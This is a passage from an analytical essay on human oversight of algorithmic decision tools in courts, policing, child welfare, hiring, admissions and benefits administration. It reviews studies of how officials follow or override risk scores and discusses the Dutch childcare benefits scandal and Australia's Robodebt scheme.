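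Later the same year, Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested different ways of showing the score to 1,156 people who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. In both tasks, people who made their own estimate before they saw the score made the best predictions. When asked how they had decided, 4.4 per cent of those assessing defendants said they had considered race, while 2.2 per cent said they had deliberately ignored it. Some thought considering race would make their predictions more accurate, and others thought it should not influence them.

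Seeing a risk score may also change what people are trying to achieve. A judge deciding on release must weigh the danger of a new offence against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ask whether a score draws attention to the danger at the expense of everything else. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on joint work with Green, reports that participants who saw scores became more risk-averse. If so, even a reviewer who uses the score in the same way for everyone may detain more people than she would have without it.

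All of these participants were laypeople, and no group received the same prediction from a human expert. Results on race among online workers are also mixed. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's findings with those of Dressel and Farid, who compared people's predictions of reoffending with an algorithm's and did not find that race affected people's judgement. Records from Kentucky's courts provide some evidence on how judges use such scores.

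### Police officers and professional judgement

Prior beliefs can reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. A police officer may doubt a recommendation because she knows how burglars behave, and reviewers are supposed to contribute this sort of knowledge. Selten and colleagues studied such beliefs among 124 Dutch officers with street-level experience, using a mock version of a system that the national police were developing.

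The officers read up to three stories, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each story they had to help close off the area. A map showed two possible locations, and the system recommended one of them. Interviews with other officers had established which location most would choose. In the robbery story, for example, most would choose the one near the motorway, because people who rob cash machines usually escape in fast cars. The researchers varied at random whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

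Officers trusted the expected recommendations more (p = .003). On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged about 5.3 for expected recommendations, compared with 4.7 for unexpected ones without an explanation and 5.0 for unexpected ones with an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing with retired officers and laypeople, reports that a combination of text and pictures raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions.

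Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted recommendations more when they confirmed what the officers already thought, but average trust in unexpected recommendations was also above the middle of the scale. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that officers trust only recommendations that confirm their views. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, but the main tests did not directly compare how often officers followed expected and unexpected advice. The study's estimates suggest that, even if trust does cause officers to follow advice, the extra trust in an expected recommendation would raise the odds of following it by only about 10 per cent.

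As with the radiologists, measuring how much of the officers' agreement was due to the system requires a comparison group that received no recommendations. Selten and colleagues had such a group but left it out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their hypotheses.

It can also be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with what one already knows. If an officer's experience and a computer model favour the same road for different reasons, the case for that road is stronger. But the agreement would not be further evidence if the officer's belief were a prejudice, or if the model had learned it from officers' past decisions. Because trusting advice that fits one's beliefs can be reasonable, the officers' results can't settle whether reviewers use stereotypes about people. They do suggest that a reviewer is unlikely to catch an error that matches her own expectations, and that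 people who make a common mistake may be reluctant to accept a model's correction.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that openly took gender and nationality into account. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

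The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants. Their work was to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and their loan repayment was the share of an investment they decided to return to a lender. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

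One group chose without help. A second received recommendations from a "fair" system that left out gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants plainly that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often, and neither very closely. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. Still, the recommendations affected the results. Professionals without a system favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. EU Policy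 Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary for a wider audience, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants beforehand which applicants they preferred. If people rely on a system selectively, their own preferences should affect their choices more when the system favours the same applicants. The researchers found that preferences affected choices to the same extent whether participants had the generic system, the fair one or no system. They nevertheless conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when it favoured the same applicants as they did.

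Both statements can be true. Suppose one manager would choose the man in 60 per cent of pairs and another in 40 per cent. If a system that always recommends the man raises both figures by 5 points, the first manager agrees with it 65 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent, although it influenced them equally. On this reading, the experiment shows the effects of prejudice and a biased system adding together, with no sign that participants gave more weight to advice that suited them.

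Pay may have discouraged participants from resisting. Most of them would have earned more by fully complying with either system than they did by making their own choices, so overriding the generic system to be fair would often have lost them money. Real recruiters can face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A benefits official does not have to consider profit, but may have targets for speed or for detecting fraud. The participants also failed to resist the bias even though, unlike most reviewers, they knew about it in advance. Officials who have to discover it for themselves may well fail too.

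### When a score weakens a stereotype

A score can also give officials better information than a stereotype does. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) compared how workers chose which reports about children to investigate with and without an algorithm's risk score. Among low-risk children, meaning those whose predicted risk was below the median, workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. Workers with the score investigated low-risk Black children at about the same rate as other low-risk children. Black children made up a small share of the sample, so the 60-point estimate is probably imprecise.

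The paper suggests that, without a score, workers compared a Black child with their general picture of Black children, and that a low score led them to compare the child with other low-risk children instead. This is compatible with the results of Green and Chen, whose participants accepted low scores equally readily for both races and treated the races differently only when the score was higher than people expected. A score could therefore reduce discrimination in low-risk cases and increase it in high-risk ones, and an agency would have to examine the two separately to find out.

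## What officials do with algorithmic advice in practice

Most participants in the experiments so far decided invented cases, or real ones that had ended long before. Officials in courts and child welfare offices use scores to make decisions that will change people's lives, and they have other cases waiting. Researchers can study these decisions in official records, but the records don't always show whether a decision was right. Nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have offended on release, and a child welfare office that leaves a family alone may never learn that a child was in danger. Because researchers can't simply count the reviewers' mistakes, they look for situations in which a new law, a random draw or, in one county, a software fault changed the advice while the cases stayed much the same.

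### Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and whether he must first post bail, a sum of money he can lose if he fails to return to court. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments a mandatory part of this process. In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, rising more for those the tool rated low or moderate risk, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

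An evaluation that ended after those first months would have greatly overstated the tool's lasting influence. The judges may have seen released defendants commit new offences, found the scores unhelpful or gone back to old habits, and release rates can't show which. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in Kentucky's courts at the time. It also can't show whether the judges who ignored the tool were correcting its errors or making their own.

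Judges in Virginia also used risk scores less as time passed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores used in sentencing people convicted of felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient to young defendants even when their scores were high. The public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected did not appear. Still, a judge who is lenient to a 19-year-old may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it because she thinks youth makes a person less blameworthy. Calling this a failure to follow good advice assumes that the only purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime.

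A tool can give a judge a prediction, an explicit recommendation, or both. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* isolates the effect of the recommendation, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a released defendant offends again, a judge who was advised to release them can point to that advice, while a judge who had no recommendation has to defend the release alone. If this is right, judges may follow a recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own judgement. The estimate applies only to marginal cases, and advice probably matters less when the facts clearly favour release or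 detention.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites an earlier paper by Albright that traced a widening racial gap in detention in Kentucky to two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The first cause would widen the gap even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The second resembles what Green and Chen found among online workers. The defendants' ages, offences and records could explain the difference in overrides, but Lee and colleagues report that Kentucky's judges were harsher to Black defendants than to comparable white ones.

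In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured the quality of judges' overrides in bail decisions from one US city. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They developed a way to estimate accuracy when researchers can observe the outcome only for some defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

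These are percentages of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in the larger group may still have been right in many individual cases. Angelova and colleagues have evidence, which they call suggestive, that the judges differed because the better ones were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. The algorithm may also lack a shocking detail in a police report, so extra information helps only an official who can tell how much weight it deserves. The study's main weakness is that nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the estimates depend on how well the method infers this. The study also covers judges in only one city, who may not be typical.

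A randomised trial can show more firmly whether a score changes decisions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) evaluated the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. The judge received the assessment in randomly selected cases. According to Lee and colleagues, the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

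This result could occur because the judge disregarded the score or because the judge already reached the same conclusions without it. Grimon and Mills, who ran the child protection trial in which a score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, also point out that the evaluation covers only one judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the Dane County trial, notes that the type of bond did not determine whether a defendant went free before trial. No case in the experiment was decided by the assessment alone, so researchers can compare the judge with the algorithm only by statistical inference.

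### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

A software fault at Allegheny County's child welfare office gave staff wrong scores, and the county was open about it. This provided a rare test of whether officials notice such errors, because an experimenter could not ethically give staff false information about children who might be in danger.

Call workers in Allegheny County decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 they began to use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. One of its models predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in",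 but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

The fault made database queries return zero for some of the model's inputs, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the staff's decisions. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because staff had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 reports with a displayed score, made between August 2016 and December 2017.

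Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but afterwards their choices followed the risk scores more closely. For reports whose correct score would make them mandatory screen-ins, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

However, staff did not follow wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They investigated reports whose correct score made them mandatory screen-ins about equally often whatever the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations supported their choices. In the 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case after more than half of the investigations into reports with scores that were too low, compared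 with 15 per cent of the rest. But opening a case is another decision by the same agency, so it is not an independent measure of danger to the child.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, which made a clear difference only at the top of the scale. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34 per cent of all reports that had it and 43 per cent of those that should not have had it. Most of these overrides removed a wrong label only if about 40 per cent or more of the labels were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the displayed scores as mostly equal or very close to the correct ones, so the share of wrong labels was probably lower, and most overrides probably went against a label that the tool had calculated correctly.

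That does not mean most of the overrides were mistakes. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, but even then the model can misjudge a family. The county also expected staff to consider what the caller said, whether anyone had recently investigated the family, and what resources were available. The study therefore provides good evidence that staff can detect faulty scores, but not a complete count of good and bad overrides.

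### Race and the decision to investigate

Cheng and colleagues (2022) used Allegheny's records to compare the decisions of staff who used the tool with the decisions the tool would have produced alone. The tool alone would have led to an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with a gap of 9 points in the staff's decisions. The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and got gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points.

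The table gives the corrected figures for reports that staff had discretion over. The last row is calculated from the published risk groups.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high-risk child | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
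| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory screen-ins | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Staff reduced the disparity that the tool alone would have produced, but the remaining disparity was only slightly smaller than before the tool was introduced.

The staff's smaller gap doesn't come merely from investigating fewer families. Investigating every high-risk child would have meant investigating 58 per cent of all children, far more than staff did, and a stricter rule would have narrowed the gap. But even investigating only the mandatory screen-ins, 26 per cent of children, would have left a gap of 11.7 points.

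It is harder to establish whether the staff made better decisions. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using the tool. With the corrected data, the staff were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say either was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define when the decision affects the outcome, since an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal from home. The staff also cared about different outcomes from the ones the tool predicted, so scoring them on those outcomes means judging them on a task they were not trying to do.

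A smaller racial gap could mean that the authorities' closer watch on Black families had led the tool to overstate the danger to their children, and that staff corrected this. It could also mean that staff left some Black children unprotected. The accuracy figures slightly support the first explanation, since the tool's accuracy differed by 13.6 points between Black and white children and the staff's by only 5.8. But these figures depend on the same disputed measure of accuracy.

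### What the staff knew that the model did not

The two Allegheny studies are the strongest evidence so far that officials can improve on an algorithm's output, and De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some reasons why. Staff had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, whereas the tool used only administrative records. Staff could also read those records themselves, so they could see a family's correct history with the agency even when the fault made the model's input show none.

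That made the errors unusually easy to catch. A low score looks odd to anyone who has just read about several earlier investigations. When a model has all the right data but still predicts wrongly, nothing in the file contradicts the score in this way. The county's experience is therefore better evidence that reviewers can notice faulty data than that they can predict better than a model with good data. The benefits model's mistake about the March deposit also left a contradiction in the file, but the official would have to find the letter to notice it.

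Experience may also have helped. The call workers had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about industrial operators who had never run a plant by hand. The tool's design could also have helped, because it displayed a number with no explanation and staff had to consult the records to learn anything about the family's past. If it had displayed its inputs, someone might have spotted the false zeros, or staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The county never varied these conditions, so nobody knows which of them helped.

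Grimon and Mills's trial also suggests that the staff's own information was important. In the county they studied, teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score that predicted a child's removal to foster care. The teams chose to consult it in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Children for whom the score was available later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups.

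The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes from the meetings and think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases. A risk score estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care, but the team has to decide whether a visit would help. A family whose circumstances have just changed may benefit more from a visit than one with a higher score whom the agency already knows well.

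The randomised part of the trial shows that the score helped the staff. To find out whether the staff also improved on the score, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what the algorithm would have done alone, because letting it decide real cases was neither legal nor practical. They estimate that the teams' decisions were more efficient and equitable than those of either the algorithm alone or a rule requiring them to investigate every child above a certain score. This finding is encouraging but less secure than the result on hospital admissions.

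Advisers at Georgia State University also seem to have used information that the algorithm in their advising programme lacked. Lee and colleagues cite a study estimating that advisers plausibly did so when choosing about two-thirds of their interventions.

### Two scores for the same applicant

An official who agrees with a score might have reached the same view without it. An experiment in university admissions, not benefits or policing, shows how large the gap between agreement and influence can be. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions round. They built two models by the same method, training one on a single year of past admissions decisions and the other on two years. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 per cent of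 applicants.

Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random. The experiment therefore tested whether an arbitrary difference between models affects decisions. It did not test how officers respond to a warning that a score is uncertain.

Officers admitted more applicants at each higher score, as they would if they were following the model. But among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily have happened by chance (p = .21). Most of the agreement between officers and models must therefore have another explanation. The most likely one is that the models had learned from the university's earlier decisions and so tended to favour the same applicants as the officers did.

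The experiment does not rule out an influence large enough to matter to applicants. Its 95 per cent confidence interval extends to an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of admission. Only about 4 per cent of the applicants with differing scores were admitted, so showing officers the higher score could have improved an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. The two scores were also usually close, differing by an average of 1.5 points across all applicants, and officers might have reacted more to a larger difference.

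Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them but disregarded small differences. The officers also worked in favourable conditions. They were experienced, they had essays and recommendation letters that the score did not fully reflect, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. A benefits official, by contrast, often faces an explicit recommendation to stop a payment. Her decision also differs because a claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money, whereas no applicant is entitled to a university place. Since no admissions decision is objectively correct, the experiment can't provide a catch rate.

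### What moves an override rate

An override rate alone is weak evidence of the quality of review, and it depends on what the agency treats as advice. In Allegheny, staff overrode a clearly defined label in 34 per cent of cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial gave only a score, so no override rate can be calculated until someone decides which scores amount to a recommendation to investigate.

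The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Pokharel and colleagues compared their model of rationed overrides with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers used more of their overrides to send households to one type of accommodation when people had recently moved out of it, and fewer when it was full. Overrides were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year. A manager who saw the rate fall during a crowded month might conclude that staff had come to trust the standard recommendation, when they had nowhere else to send people.

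The St. Louis caseworkers did not see an algorithm's recommendation. Pokharel and colleagues inferred a standard rule from past assignments and counted departures from it as overrides, so some of these overrides may be cases the inferred rule described badly. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern over the week and the year.

Public pressure can also lower the override rate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Someone monitoring only how often the judges agreed with the algorithm would have thought their decisions improved before the vote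 and worsened after it, but the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

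## Working conditions that weaken or support review

Elections put outside pressure on judges, while agencies influence their own officials, mostly through ordinary management. Agencies decide how many cases an official must finish, which documents appear on the screen, who must approve a disagreement with the algorithm, and what happens to an official whose override turns out badly. These choices can lower the catch rate even if every official is skilled and unprejudiced.

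### Time and output targets

A manager who sets a daily number of cases also sets the average time for each one. The benefits official with fifty claims a day will tend to stop reading once she finds support for the recommendation. In the March case, the bank record provides that support within a minute, and nobody will ask why she missed the sister's letter as long as she finishes her fifty claims.

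A target can also make careful work look wasteful if another office gets the benefit. In the United States, examiners in state offices make the first decision on claims for disability benefits, and claimants they refuse can ask for a hearing. The Social Security Administration (SSA) requires examiners to use a program called eCAT, which records their analysis as they work. *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, assessed the software during its national introduction. The same office later audited a sample of 500 initial decisions and 500 hearing cases. The initial decisions came from states where one examiner could decide many claims without a medical consultant's approval. Those made with eCAT took longer but were better documented, and cases that went on to a hearing took less time if eCAT had been used.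 If the agency judged examiners only by the number of claims they finished, the extra documentation would count against them.

Outsiders can rarely find out how long a reviewer spends on a case. The UK Home Office, for example, uses an Electronic Monitoring Review Tool for people required to wear a GPS ankle tag on immigration bail. The tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person stays on a tag, and it recommends whether to keep the tag or switch to a device not fitted to the body. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that officials used the tool in more than 1,700 quarterly reviews over 80 days in 2023. That is about 21 reviews a day, but each could have taken an hour or a few minutes, depending on how many officials shared the work.

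### Software that orders the reasoning

An agency can narrow a decision before any program recommends an outcome. American disability law requires examiners to determine, in five steps, whether the claimant is working, how severe the impairment is, whether it matches a listed condition, whether the claimant can do their old job, and whether they can do any other. The eCAT software takes the examiner through these steps in a series of screens with required fields, then produces the official explanation of the decision, which administrative law judges and federal courts later read.

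The steps come from regulations, but Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that the software still affects how examiners apply the law, because it determines the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see at each point. The agency once changed eCAT, without changing the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular rule to decide a claim. The rule belonged to a set that combines a claimant's capacity for work with age, education and experience.

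Talbert, a data scientist, worries most about the record. If the software leaves no room for reasoning that the law permits, that reasoning will be missing from the explanation, and a judge will have no reason to ask why. The judge may assume that the examiner considered the point and rejected it. A claimant cannot easily challenge the omission, since nothing in the explanation shows that the software caused it.

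But a fixed order of questions also protects claimants from an official's odd habits, such as the Dutch grants officers' practice of giving girls less. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that eCAT promoted consistent use of policy and helped to train examiners, and expected that it could bring states' approval rates closer to the national average. Blocking the rule may have prevented mistakes, since the agency said it wanted to stop examiners applying it by accident. Talbert's argument is about what such software can do, and he does not show that eCAT led examiners to refuse people who qualified.

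The change in Talbert's other example had a clearer effect on outcomes. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people, and it removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. Talbert cites a study estimating that this cut releases by half. After the change, an officer who thought someone should be released had to override the tool. Override counts from before and after are therefore not comparable, because the officers' task had changed.

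Review also depends on how much of the model's reasoning the official can see. If the benefits official sees only "stop payment", she has to search the whole file for the cause, but if she also sees that the model counted a deposit in March as earnings, she knows which document would settle the question. However, a displayed reason can discourage her from looking elsewhere. The Allegheny researchers feared this might happen if the county's tool were to summarise a family's records.

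### Authority to disagree and to correct the record

An official may have formal authority and still be unable to use it. The EDPS notes that people may not override a recommendation because they fear the consequences, particularly if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to question a system that works with specialised data. It cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020, which gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but its members had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The advisers oversaw a whole system rather than single cases, but an official who can only send her doubts to a manager is in much the same position.

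Correcting records became harder for British border staff when the Home Office replaced its border information platform with a system called Helios in October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the Home Office had no dedicated way to report inaccurate records and told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

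In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff might not have reported errors at all because they did not know how. It later introduced a temporary reporting system. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The errors had led to people being wrongly held for extra checks.

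These officers could apparently recognise many of the errors, so training them to spot errors better would have helped little. An officer who realised that a record was wrong might still let the traveller through, but the record would stay in the system and could stop the same person on the next trip. A catch rate measured at the desk would not show this problem, because a corrected decision counts as a success even if the record is never fixed.

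A public description of a system may cover an official's authority without showing whether she can use it. Caseworkers in one Dutch city decide who qualifies for benefits with the help of Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules. The city's public register of algorithms describes their discretion over the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups to map how the system worked. The participants helped identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals and decisions that people could not contest.

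### The effort of an override: the Home Office's IPIC tool

Officials with the authority to disagree with a recommendation may still avoid doing so if it takes more work. This is the main complaint about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool that uses hand-written rules to search immigration records and recommend what officials should consider doing next in a case. It lists the results in order of priority, and an official accepts or rejects each one.

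The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted user guides and other documents after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The Home Office, however, stated in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how well officials reviewed the recommendations.

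Rejecting a recommendation took more work at the moment of choice because it required a written reason, but it did not necessarily take more work overall, since accepting one created a later data-entry task in another system. An official who is tired or behind schedule may respond mostly to the immediate effort and accept, but one who dislikes the later data entry could have a reason to reject. Only a comparison of officials' choices with the correct ones would show which effect was stronger, and the user guides do not contain the data for that.

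Both sides may be right about targets, because a department can set no target for accepting recommendations and still expect officials to clear a certain number of cases. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" and asks what would stop officials from approving recommendations because it is easier. The lack of an acceptance target would not by itself stop officials from doing this.

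They also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the regulator that the tool only suggests which case to work on next, and does not advise whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in Britain. If the tool only sets priorities, an official who carelessly accepts a recommendation mainly brings a case forward, and another official may still examine it properly. The harm can be far greater if officials treat the recommendation as advice on the decision itself.

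Privacy International quotes lawyers who say Home Office records sometimes show officials accepting IPIC recommendations without giving reasons. The lawyers have also seen no evidence that their clients knew about the tool. A migrant who does not know about a recommendation cannot send the official information that contradicts it, which makes review harder as well as less fair.

In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and the ankle tag tool. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may legally count as solely automated. Computer Weekly reports that the regulator was investigating.

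Requiring extra steps for an override does not always stop officials from overriding. Allegheny's call workers often overrode the mandatory label even though they needed a supervisor's approval, and the caller's account and the family's records gave them specific evidence to show the supervisor. Having to write an explanation is less of a burden for an official with strong evidence than for one who only suspects that something is wrong, so this requirement may prevent some bad overrides along with some good ones.

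### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Several of these conditions occurred together in the Netherlands. The tax authority's benefits department paid parents an advance towards childcare and later checked whether they had qualified. As the law was then interpreted, a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay the entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

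The department used a risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to choose which applications staff should examine by hand. In a July 2020 report on how the department processed applicants' nationality, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who examined the high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had selected them.

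An official who knows that the model has flagged a family, but not why, has to find the reason herself. She asks for more documents than she would from other families, which makes her more likely to find a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that small defect can lead to a demand for full repayment, which seems to confirm the score. If the department then uses the case to train the model as an example of an incorrect application, the model can give similar families higher risk scores.

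Investigators could also introduce prejudice independently of the model. The Data Protection Authority found that when officials suspected organised fraud, they sometimes searched for applicants by nationality. In one case, the department suspected some people with Ghanaian nationality and requested data on all applicants with that nationality. A separate fraud team investigated childcare agencies and treated their customers as a group. In 2014, it stopped payments to roughly 300 families who used one childminding agency, before anyone had established what each family had done.

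The model was therefore one of several causes, and many of the worst cases started with human suspicion. But both ways of selecting cases sent investigators to people who already attracted suspicion, and the strict rules made small administrative faults look like proof that the suspicion was justified. A manual check could have broken this cycle only if officials had been free to decide that a family had made a minor mistake and owed little or nothing.

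The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, had warned in writing that it had acted wrongly towards the families from the childminding agency and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow her advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month before the civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third study gave their answers.

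### Robodebt and the missing human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts with simple arithmetic and did not need an advanced model. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Officials had previously investigated differences themselves, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under the scheme, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the computer divided the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

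Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income in the thirteen fortnights when she receives a benefit. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so the computer calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 and must repay some or all of her benefit. The annual total is correct. The only error is the assumption that she earned it evenly, which an official could have spotted from one payslip.

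Removing the official greatly increased the number of notices the department sent, to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height. The manual process had handled roughly that many in a year. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it.

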